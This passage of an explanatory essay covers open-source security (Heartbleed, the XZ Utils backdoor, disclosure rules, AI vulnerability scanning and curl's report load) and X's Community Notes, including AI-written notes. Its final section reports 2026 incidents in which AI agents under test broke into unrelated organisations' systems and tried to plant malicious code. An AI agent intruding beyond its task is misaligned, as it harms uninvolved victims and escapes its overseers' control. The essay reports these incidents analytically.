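Bombing has followed IAEA findings twice, and Iran says the attackers used the inspectors' legal authority as cover. It also says normal inspections are impossible under threat of attack. The agency replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force regardless, but also holds that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. That may settle the matter legally, but a government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason not to tell anyone where its uranium is, even if it has no plan to build a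 weapon.

The United States has since tried to get the information from individuals, offering up to $20 million and possible relocation to anyone with knowledge of Iran's nuclear work. Iran called the offer "appalling" and suggested that it could tempt inspectors to spy. An informant might well know things that satellites can't show. The uranium fits into a few dozen containers, so inspectors with access could count it easily, but a government that wanted to hide it could also move it easily.

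## Security flaws in open-source software

Inspectors can track enriched uranium because few places make it and nobody can copy it. Software is easy to copy, and open-source developers encourage people to do so. They publish the source code, the text that programmers write, and let anyone read, change and reuse it, usually for free. Banks, hospitals and phones depend on this code, and unpaid volunteers maintain much of it. A mistake in one small component can expose millions of machines to attack, including machines whose owners have never heard of that component.

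### Raymond's claim

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond, makes the best-known argument that crowds can find such mistakes. In the cathedral model, a small group works in private and releases a version only when it seems sound. In the bazaar model, which Raymond saw in Linus Torvalds's Linux operating system, developers release unfinished versions every few weeks and let a crowd of users look for problems. Raymond tried the bazaar method on his own email program, fetchmail, and concluded that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he called Linus's Law. In a longer, more careful version, he wrote that with enough testers and co-developers, people will quickly understand almost every problem, and the fix will be "obvious to someone".

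The short version is especially well known in discussions of security, according to the course notes in Loyola University Chicago's *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*. But security is a harder test than the one Raymond ran. People who run into an ordinary bug complain about it, but a security flaw may cause no trouble until someone attacks, so even a million users may have nothing to report.

### Heartbleed

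OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. On 31 December 2011, the project accepted a new feature from a German doctoral student who had left out a safety check. The colleague who reviewed the code didn't notice the omission. After the feature was released on 14 March 2012, anyone on the internet could read fragments of an affected server's memory, which might contain passwords or the site's secret key.

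Nobody reported the mistake for two years. Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, had found it by 21 March 2014, when his colleagues wrote a fix for Google's own servers. Google told OpenSSL on 1 April. At almost the same time, engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security-testing firm, found the flaw independently and told Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which contacted OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL had planned to announce the flaw on 9 April, but the second discovery suggested that other people might know about it, so the project published the fix on 7 April.

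A few companies, including Cloudflare and Akamai, had heard about the flaw early and were already safe, but Yahoo learned of it at the same time as everyone else. Within about two days, someone had used the flaw to take some 900 taxpayers' social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

The computer scientist Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that the flaw had exposed between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites. The largest sites all patched within about two days, but smaller ones took longer. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the whole internet on four consecutive days and found that the number of vulnerable machines fell by 17 per cent, from about 1.76 million on 10 April to 1.47 million on 13 April, with administrators working through the weekend.

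Installing the Heartbleed fix wasn't enough, because attackers might already have copied a site's secret key. Each site also needed a new certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, and had to cancel the old one. University of Maryland's *UMD Cyber Experts Discover Lapses in Heartbleed Bug Fix* describes a study of more than a million popular American sites. It found that three weeks after the bug was announced, more than 87 per cent of the vulnerable certificates had still not been cancelled.

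Li and colleagues also tested whether warnings would help. They took about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and emailed the operators of some of them. These operators were nearly 50 per cent more likely to patch than those who had not yet been warned.

Raymond's defenders reply, probably correctly, that too few people examined OpenSSL's code. The project had one full-time employee and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although a large part of the web relied on it. But this reply makes Raymond's claim hard to test, because any flaw that survives for years can be taken as proof that too few people were looking. The number of people who use a program is a poor guide to how many read its code. The people who found Heartbleed were paid specialists, much closer to the "dedicated few" of Raymond's cathedral than to his crowd. Technology companies later gave the Linux Foundation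 several million dollars to pay for work on neglected components such as OpenSSL.

### XZ Utils

Heartbleed was an honest mistake, but ten years later somebody deliberately exploited the openness of a volunteer project, XZ Utils. Most versions of Linux include this set of tools for compressing files, which Lasse Collin maintained in his spare time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Someone using the name Jia Tan begins sending Collin useful improvements |
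| Spring 2022 | Other accounts, probably fake, complain that Collin works too slowly and should share control |
| June 2022 | Collin replies that this is an unpaid hobby and mentions his mental health |
| By early 2023 | Tan can change the code directly and publish releases |
| 24 February 2024 | Tan releases version 5.6.0 with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's machines |
| 9 March 2024 | Tan releases version 5.6.1, which also contains it |
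| 28 March 2024 | Andres Freund privately warns Debian and other distributors of Linux |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund publishes his findings, and distributors withdraw both versions |

Freund worked on the PostgreSQL database and told readers he was not a security analyst, according to Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack*. While using a test version of Debian, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than they should and used too much processor time. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), described "a few odd symptoms" over several weeks. He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the problem to XZ Utils itself. He judged that Tan was probably involved rather than another victim, because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

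Other people were involved too, though the popular story of a lone engineer leaves them out. Three hours after Freund's post, Ivan Delalande (2024) replied that he hoped recent changes to the Linux kernel involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. Freund's follow-up that day quotes the mailing list's moderator, who thanked many others for their help and said private feedback had improved Freund's post before publication.

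The response came 34 days after the first tainted release. The affected systems were mostly very new or constantly updated versions of Linux, according to Linux Compatible. Ordinary companies seldom run these versions on important servers. New stable versions of Fedora and Ubuntu were due in late April, about 60 days after the tainted release, and Tan had been urging distributors to adopt the new code. The response therefore came roughly a month before those versions could have spread the code more widely.

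This is one of the best modern examples of a distributed response, and one of the luckiest. Freund had local knowledge in Hayek's sense, since he knew how long a login on his own machine should take, and he could trace the delay because the code was open. But the working backdoor existed only in the packaged releases, as Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains, so having more people read the project's public repository would not have exposed it. If Tan had written a faster backdoor, Freund might never have investigated. Openness had also allowed Tan to join the project, and nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

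### Numbers, deadlines and warnings

Volunteers found the backdoor, but they relied on a system with central parts. The first is a shared list of flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which MITRE, a non-profit funded by the American government, started in 1999. Each flaw gets one number, so a programmer in Sweden and a hospital in Ohio know they are discussing the same flaw. In April 2025, the government extended MITRE's contract just before the list's funding was due to run out.

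Several hundred organisations can now assign CVE numbers. One is curl, whose software moves data across the internet and runs in an estimated thirty billion places, including cars and televisions. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explains that each confirmed flaw gets a CVE number and a detailed advisory. Security teams around the world check and update their systems in response to each number, so he doesn't want to issue one for a problem that will never hurt anybody.

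Someone who disagrees can appeal. In February 2026 a researcher asked MITRE to overrule curl's maintainers, who had fixed a bug in December but considered it too unlikely to cause harm to deserve a CVE number. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and agreed with them on 24 June. The appeal took more than four months, which supports Garreau's complaint about slow institutions, but the delay did no damage because the bug was already fixed.

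A second shared practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, they prepare a fix, and both sides publish at about the same time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. The deadline gives maintainers time to work but keeps them from delaying indefinitely. The curl project sends private reports to a few trusted people. Under an older version of its policy, the team also gave Linux distributors the fix before the announcement, and made the corrected code public no more than 48 hours before the release. Coordinated disclosure is close to what the Ostroms called polycentric governance, since thousands of independent projects follow similar rules without a common owner. But the rules don't determine which companies should be told first, as Heartbleed showed.

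Governments mainly issue warnings. The American cybersecurity agency CISA told people to go back to an older version of XZ Utils on the day Freund published his findings. Since 2021 it has kept a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It has ordered federal agencies to fix them by set dates, but private companies can ignore the list. In March 2017 a government team warned about a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building websites, one day after its developers had published a fix. The credit agency Equifax received the warning and told its staff to patch within 48 hours, but they missed a vulnerable system. Attackers got in two months later and stole the personal details of about 147 million people.

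Governments also look for flaws that they can use. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that America's National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed for about two years and kept quiet. The agency denied it, and no one has proved the claim. But a spy agency has a reason to keep flaws secret, so the public may not benefit even if the agency finds them quickly.

### The race to patch

Publishing a fix starts a race between users, who need to install it, and attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit the flaws they used in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Another firm, VulnCheck, found that about a third of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2025 had been used in attacks on or before the day they were made public, too early for patching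 to prevent the first attacks.

Users are much slower to install patches. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of their instances of flaws on CISA's list of those known to have been exploited. ActiveState, which sells services for managing open-source software, says critical flaws take more than 60 days to fix on average. Attackers never use most published flaws, so many of these delays do no harm, but administrators can't always tell in advance which delays will.

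A small example shows why finding flaws faster may not help much. Suppose 100,000 servers run a program with an unknown flaw. Once someone reports it, the developers need 14 days to publish a fix, and attackers are ready to exploit the flaw five days after the fix comes out. A new search tool finds the flaw on day 10 instead of day 100, so the fix comes out on day 24 instead of day 114. The table shows how many servers are still vulnerable afterwards if half of the remaining vulnerable servers get the fix every 55 days (roughly Verizon's rate) or every five days.

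| Days after the fix comes out | Vulnerable servers, halving every 55 days | Vulnerable servers, halving every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (attackers are ready) | 93,900 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 68,500 | 1,600 |
| 55 | 50,000 | 50 |

These numbers are the same whether the search took 10 days or 100. Finding the flaw 90 days sooner protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found it first. Faster patching helps either way, and in this example it leaves about 67,000 fewer servers exposed after a month.

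### What AI systems find

AI systems have made searching for flaws far quicker. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on open-source code before releasing the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), the model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws without special instructions, and a person checked each one.

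Two months later Anthropic decided that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners. By 22 May Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

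Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of what happened to the findings, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
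| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, so the models seldom reported problems that didn't exist. Their severity ratings were less reliable, and in May reviewers agreed with only 62 per cent of the high or critical ratings they checked. The company reported these figures about its own product, although it also publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later confirm that it hasn't changed the details.

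The most important result, in the last row, is that maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, and Anthropic can miss a patch that nobody announces. Even so, the company calls human checking the bottleneck, and some maintainers have asked it to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies that used an Anthropic tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could pay their own staff to fix the flaws instead of having to persuade maintainers they didn't know.

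AI systems have supplied many of the eyes that Raymond wanted, but the fixing still depends on the same few people.

### The load on curl

By the spring of 2026, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure*. He normally worked about 50 hours a week, including late nights, but he was now working more than ever, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

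From 2019, curl paid researchers over $100,000 in rewards for finding 87 real flaws. By 2024, some people were using chatbots to produce plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. Such reports became much more common in 2025, and the share of reports that described a real flaw fell that year from above 15 per cent to below 5 per cent. According to LWN, Stenberg added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. When he banned people, they opened new accounts. He stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

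By then the models were improving, and from about March most of the reports were accurate. That made his problem worse in one way, because a team can't ignore a real flaw the way it can ignore nonsense.

Stenberg had also accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview, but it never came through, and someone else ran the scan for him. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the scan reported five "confirmed" flaws, which his team reduced to one of low severity. He concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", since other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl. But he thinks AI tools in general find far more flaws than older automated checkers did, and that projects that don't use them are leaving flaws for attackers to find.

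In July the maintainers took a holiday and, for the whole month, accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support. Stenberg wrote that if there was an emergency, they would read about it in August.

On 15 September a researcher using a new Anthropic scanning service reported the first high-severity flaw in curl since October 2023. The flaw could, in rare conditions, have let a malicious server take control of a program sending it a file. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. This weakens Stenberg's verdict from May somewhat, though it is only one flaw and Anthropic hasn't said which model the service uses.

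The service's next batch, 45 supposed vulnerabilities sent to curl on 5 November, was less impressive. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counts five real vulnerabilities, all minor, along with 36 ordinary bugs and three reports that weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. Most of the batch described problems that no user had ever run into. The AI tools are good at finding the kind of flaw that Raymond's crowd tends to miss, but much of what they find hardly matters, and a person has to read all of it to tell which findings do.

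Since 26 October, the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public. It returned to this open, distributed approach because secrecy had become too much work. Stenberg hopes that more people will help to judge and fix the flaws, but admits that attackers will have slightly more time to exploit them. By late November, the team had confirmed 81 flaws for the year.

### Early access for defenders

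Anthropic argued in May that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If everyone got such a model on the same day, attackers could start using it at once, while defenders would still have to find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes. Giving defenders the strongest models first lets them do some of that work beforehand. This is top-down governance by a company, and in Wildavsky's terms it puts anticipation ahead of resilience.

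This should work in cases like Firefox. Mozilla can search its own code and employs people who can repair it, and most copies of the browser update themselves. But the head start is limited, partly because freely downloadable models tend to catch up with the best restricted ones within months. At Verizon's rate, half of the affected systems would still lack a given fix almost two months into that period. Stenberg's experience also suggests that widely available tools may already find most of the same flaws, in which case restricting the strongest model holds attackers back less than its developer hopes.

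The main objection to staged access is that it protects the companies that were already best protected. Small projects could apply for Claude access through a separate programme, but they needed at least 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub or a million downloads a month from one package library, according to FlowHunt's *Project Glasswing*. A component can be essential without being popular by these measures. Most people who depended on XZ Utils, for example, had never chosen to install it and had no reason to give it a star.

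OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried to address this with a defensive programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a part of the programme in which engineers check AI findings before passing them to open-source maintainers and help write the fixes. OpenAI's partner in this work, the security firm Trail of Bits, had warned that the models can produce "a firehose of security findings", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. In August OpenAI began offering its cyber models through more security companies, as it described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026).

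OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, starting in the United States. Those with priority include water companies, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. Mboizi's (2026) *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that the most sensitive capabilities still require extra checks. It is too early to say how well any of this works. Many of the flaws found through Daybreak are still under coordinated disclosure, so outsiders have little to examine, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*.

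The objection is right about small projects, but access is probably a smaller problem for them than a lack of people to deal with the results. Anthropic had sent reports to 680 projects by November, and most of them didn't need the model to receive one. Stenberg didn't much mind that someone else ran his scan, because he had no time to experiment. Checking reports before maintainers receive them, as Patch the Planet does, seems more useful to small projects than another scanner.

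At its launch, Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Stenberg would like the companies that build products on curl to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect them to.

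## Crowd-written corrections on social media

Daniel Stenberg's small team has to judge every curl report itself, but the social network X, formerly Twitter, leaves a similar job to its users. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Software then displays the notes that people with differing views find helpful. Twitter began testing the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch and extended it worldwide in December 2022.

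Engineers designed X's system of crowd-written corrections, whereas nobody planned the boat evacuation of Manhattan. X publishes the code and most of the data, so researchers can measure how well the system works. Each note appears directly under the mistake it corrects, which is an advantage over a printer's errata list.

### How the software chooses notes

In a simple vote, whichever camp had more raters would win. X uses a method called bridging instead, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. A rater marks a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software searches for the numbers that best reproduce everyone's ratings with this formula:

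predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is an overall average, and i_u is higher for a rater who tends to like most notes. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of opinion, so their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software infers these positions from who has agreed with whom before, without labels for who is on the left or right. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms.

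X displays a note when its helpfulness score, i_n, reaches 0.40. The system's designers gave that threshold in *Birdwatch* (2022), and researchers replicating the system still use it, as in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). A note that scores −0.08 or below counts as unhelpful, and one that scores in between needs more ratings.

Suppose that μ + i_u is 0.3 for every rater, and that raters have a factor of +1 in camp A and −1 in camp B. Camp A loves the first note and camp B rejects it. Both camps moderately like the second.

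| | Note praised by one camp | Note liked by both |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 90 ratings, average 1.0 | 10 ratings, average 0.8 |
| Camp B | 10 ratings, average 0 | 10 ratings, average 0.8 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Note's factor, f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's own term, i_n | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

For the first note, the formula has to satisfy 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 for camp A and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0 for camp B. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.2. This result doesn't depend on the number of raters in each camp, so another thousand fans in camp A would not change it. The second note has fewer ratings and a lower average, but it clears the threshold.

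The real software also penalises large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on i_n as on f_n. This hardly changes the example, but it matters when only one camp rates a note. If only the 90 people in camp A had rated the first note, any pair of values with i_n + f_n = 0.7 would fit their ratings. The penalty favours the pair in which f_n is five times i_n, so i_n would be about 0.12, well below the threshold.

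X runs several versions of this model for different regions and topics and adds further checks, but outsiders can still audit the results. *Request a Note* (2025) reports that rerunning the code produced the same status as X for 99.7 per cent of notes. The company decides how to count users' judgements and could change the formula at any time, though people would probably notice.

### What a displayed note does

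The largest study of how notes affect sharing is by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. They collected 237,677 English-language posts that attracted at least one proposed note between October 2022 and June 2024. They paired posts that displayed a note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how reposting changed in each group around the time the note appeared.

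Displayed notes cut later reposts by 62 per cent on average. The reduction was 39 per cent in the first hour and reached 68 per cent by the twelfth. Notes also roughly doubled the odds that authors would delete their posts. Authors deleted 17.3 per cent of the posts with displayed notes and 9.8 per cent of the others.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, and the posts that earned a note may have differed in ways the matching missed. But the two groups followed similar trends in the hours before the note appeared, which makes the result more believable. A 2025 study by Isaac Slaughter and others found a smaller drop in reposts, 46 per cent compared with 62 per cent. A note clearly reduces sharing, probably by between a half and two-thirds.

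Notes have also done well on medical claims. Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 paper in the medical journal *JAMA* and judged 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. That figure doesn't show how many false claims about vaccines never got a note.

Most proposed notes are never shown publicly. Chuai and colleagues found that X had displayed only 10.1 per cent of them. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) put the rate at 10.85 per cent across all languages in data from June 2026, so the rate has barely changed.

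### Eighteen hours against six

The system's worst weakness is its slowness. In the 2024 study, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post was published. Posts that eventually received a note took an average of only 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours.

A rough calculation, using reposts as a stand-in for views, shows how much this matters. The assumptions are that half of the remaining reposts happen every 6.25 hours and that a note prevents 62 per cent of those still to come.

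| Note appears after | Reposts still to come | Share of all reposts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 80% | 50% |
| 6.25 hours | 50% | 31% |
| 18.1 hours | 13% | 8% |

A note that appears at the median delay and cuts subsequent reposting by nearly two-thirds prevents about a twelfth of all reposts. The actual share may be smaller, because late notes were less effective. Those displayed 20 to 24 hours after the post cut later reposts by only 46 per cent.

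A late note can still reach people who have already seen the post. X notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to the post, but only after the note has been visible for 24 hours. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to send them direct messages instead, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). The messages wouldn't help someone who read and believed the post but didn't interact with it.

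### Notes drafted by AI

X announced in July 2025 that it would let AI systems write notes, and it admitted the first system on 2 September. The arrangement follows *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them.

A new AI writer has to pass automated quality checks on 50 trial notes. X then limits how many notes it may publish according to its score, which is the share of its notes that raters approved minus the share they rejected. A writer with a score of 10 per cent may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may publish 500. These limits are a bit like the graduated penalties that Elinor Ostrom found in well-run fisheries, except that the company sets them.

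The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. In June 2026, this writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those displayed, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings, according to the company's own staff (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). It saves raters' time partly by deleting its notes when early ratings are poor.

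X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. AI-written notes mostly seem to add to human ones rather than replace them. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had no note proposed by a human, and 30 per cent had none proposed by an AI writer.

The evidence on whether AI writers are faster is mixed. When the SpaceXAI writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, SpaceXAI's came first 60 per cent of the time. But Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that, on posts where both people and AI had proposed notes, 66 per cent of the human notes came before the AI note.

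Much of the difference is probably due to which posts each AI writer could see, and when. Li and Bakker's writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. The SpaceXAI writer also uses a broader feed, which can include a post after a single user questions it, for example by asking the chatbot Grok whether it is true. But half of the posts in that feed are more than three hours old when they first appear. By the arithmetic above, nearly 30 per cent of the reposts have happened before the AI starts writing, and people still have to rate what it writes.

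The evidence that raters like AI notes is better. Li and Bakker compared 1,614 of their AI notes with 1,332 human notes, using more than 108,000 ratings. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher, but the advantage was smaller among strong partisans, especially on the right. Raters also tended to say the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources.

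X nevertheless displayed only 13 per cent of these AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and so collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes.

All of these results measure approval rather than truth. SpaceXAI trains one of its models on notes that people previously found helpful, so the model could learn to write what raters like even when it is false. The AI note writer also runs on versions of Grok. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Grok has spread false information about a terrorist attack in France and about the Holocaust. Human raters are meant to catch such errors, but they are volunteers, and some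 presumably don't open the links.

There also aren't enough raters. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings before X will display it, and 54 per cent of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer. The maintainers of curl are similarly short of reviewers.

### Silence on elections

In October 2026, NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on 189 posts on X that repeated false claims about the coming midterm elections. Despite the growth in AI notes, only 13 of the posts, or 6.9 per cent, carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). One post, which presented extended voting hours in Dallas as proof of fraud, had been up for more than seven months without a note and had over 270,000 views. Musk's own account had spread four of the false claims, also without notes.

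NewsGuard picked posts that matched its own database of debunked claims, so the sample doesn't represent all political posts. The count also includes both posts that nobody wrote a note for and posts with notes that raters couldn't agree on, without distinguishing them.

An election researcher who built an AI bot to write corrections describes the difficulties in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. Official websites can settle when the polls close. But to check a rumour about a video of a poll worker, someone has to find out where and when it was filmed and what was happening, and reliable information may not exist yet. Even when the bot writes an accurate, neutral correction, raters may not approve it.

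Defenders of bridging can reply that this silence is partly deliberate. A note that only one camp accepts probably wouldn't persuade the other, and displaying it could erode the trust that makes the system useful. That is a good argument for leaving opinions and disputed interpretations alone, but it is much less convincing when the question has a plain answer. For example, another uncorrected post claimed that New York and California had made it illegal to ask voters for identification, and anyone can look up whether such a law exists.

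Notes on political claims can still appear. One answered a claim that 30 people in San Diego had registered to vote illegally using mailbox addresses at a UPS store. It explained that the addresses belonged to homes in the same development. People in both camps can check a specific fact like this.

Some corrections may fail to appear because the formula gives each rater only one position on one line. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second line improved its predictions. The first line roughly separates the political left from the right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

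Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had displayed 71.5 per cent of those nearest the middle of the second line, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. The notes furthest from the middle may have been worse. But two people in the same party can disagree about whether to believe a health agency, and the current model can't count agreement between them as bridging a divide.

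### Organised voting

Bridging also assumes that raters make up their own minds. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a conspiracy account called Shadow of Ezra that posted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. A note refuting the claim earned helpful status within about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost that status. Researchers found at least twenty other such requests from that channel and one other.

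The campaign may not have caused the note to lose its status, since notes sometimes lose it without a campaign. But the threat is plausible, because small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared in computer simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues in 2025.

The basic formula gives some protection against manipulation, because a crowd of raters from one camp mostly shifts a note's factor. It protects less against people who first build up a record of rating like the other side. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that X therefore looks for groups of accounts that rate alike and tries to predict which notes will lose their status.

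These safeguards make notes harder to manipulate but slower to appear. Since March 2025, X has made every note that meets the standard wait 30 minutes for more ratings, and up to three hours if its software predicts that the note will lose its status. A typical post collects half its reposts in 6.25 hours, so a three-hour delay takes up almost half of that time.

### Professional fact-checkers and Meta

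Professional fact-checkers can take hours or days to investigate a claim, and there are too few of them to examine everything. Many people also distrust them. In surveys cited by Chuai and colleagues, half of American adults and 70 per cent of Republicans said fact-checkers were biased. A note approved by people from both sides may reach readers who would ignore a professional.

But the volunteers also use the professionals' work. A 2023 comparison by Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman found that community fact-checking was faster, but tended to build on professional fact-checks when a false claim was already common. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that notes on previously documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Another 2025 study concluded that volunteers relied on professional fact-checkers only to a limited extent overall. These findings are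 compatible if volunteers can correct simple errors themselves and turn to professionals for claims that take investigation.

This matters because Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced on 7 January 2025 that it would replace outside fact-checkers in the United States with community notes. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", which the fact-checkers deny. Meta began testing notes that March, starting with X's published algorithm. It also ended its practice of showing posts to fewer people after fact-checkers rated them poorly.

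Meta's *Community Notes* states that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written", but the company decides where the system operates and what happens to a post that receives a note. It has also accepted that notes may not suit every country. Later in 2025, Meta (2025) asked its Oversight Board, a body it funds to review its moderation decisions, which factors should lead it to exclude a country.

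In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. The Oversight Board said notes were not an adequate replacement, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. The article came from the news agency AFP, which has a stake in the outcome because it takes part in Meta's fact-checking programme in 26 languages.

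The board's view seems right on the evidence from X. Notes are a useful addition, especially for factual errors that don't divide people politically. But if Meta stops paying for investigations, volunteers and AI writers that search the web will have fewer of them to cite.

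## AI agents and freely downloadable AI models

The AI systems that write notes for X only propose them, and people decide whether anyone else sees them. An AI agent has more freedom because it pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, usually without anyone approving each step. In 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were training or testing broke into, or tried to break into, the computers of people who had nothing to do with the work.

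### Who noticed first

| Event in 2026 | Who noticed first | Delay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Claude models break into three organisations during Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | About three months for the earliest cases | Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and began telling the victims on 27 July |
| 19 June: an OpenAI agent gets into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 54 days to notice, then 29 more to tell the government | The agency that runs the portal took it offline on 15 September |
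| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, though an OpenAI team had seen related misbehaviour in late May | A few days for Hugging Face; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face shut the intruders out; OpenAI stopped the tests and locked the model away |
| 25–28 July: agents in a British test try to slip malicious code into a public project | Probably the project's maintainer | Up to three days before the testers noticed | The maintainer refused the code; the testers stopped every run within an hour of their alert |

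Most of the evidence about these events comes from the organisations whose agents caused them. The main exception is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous AI system had spent a weekend moving through part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face's monitoring software, which uses a language model to separate real alarms from daily noise, flagged the intrusion. Staff then used AI tools to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. They closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and told the police, but they did not know whose AI system had broken in.

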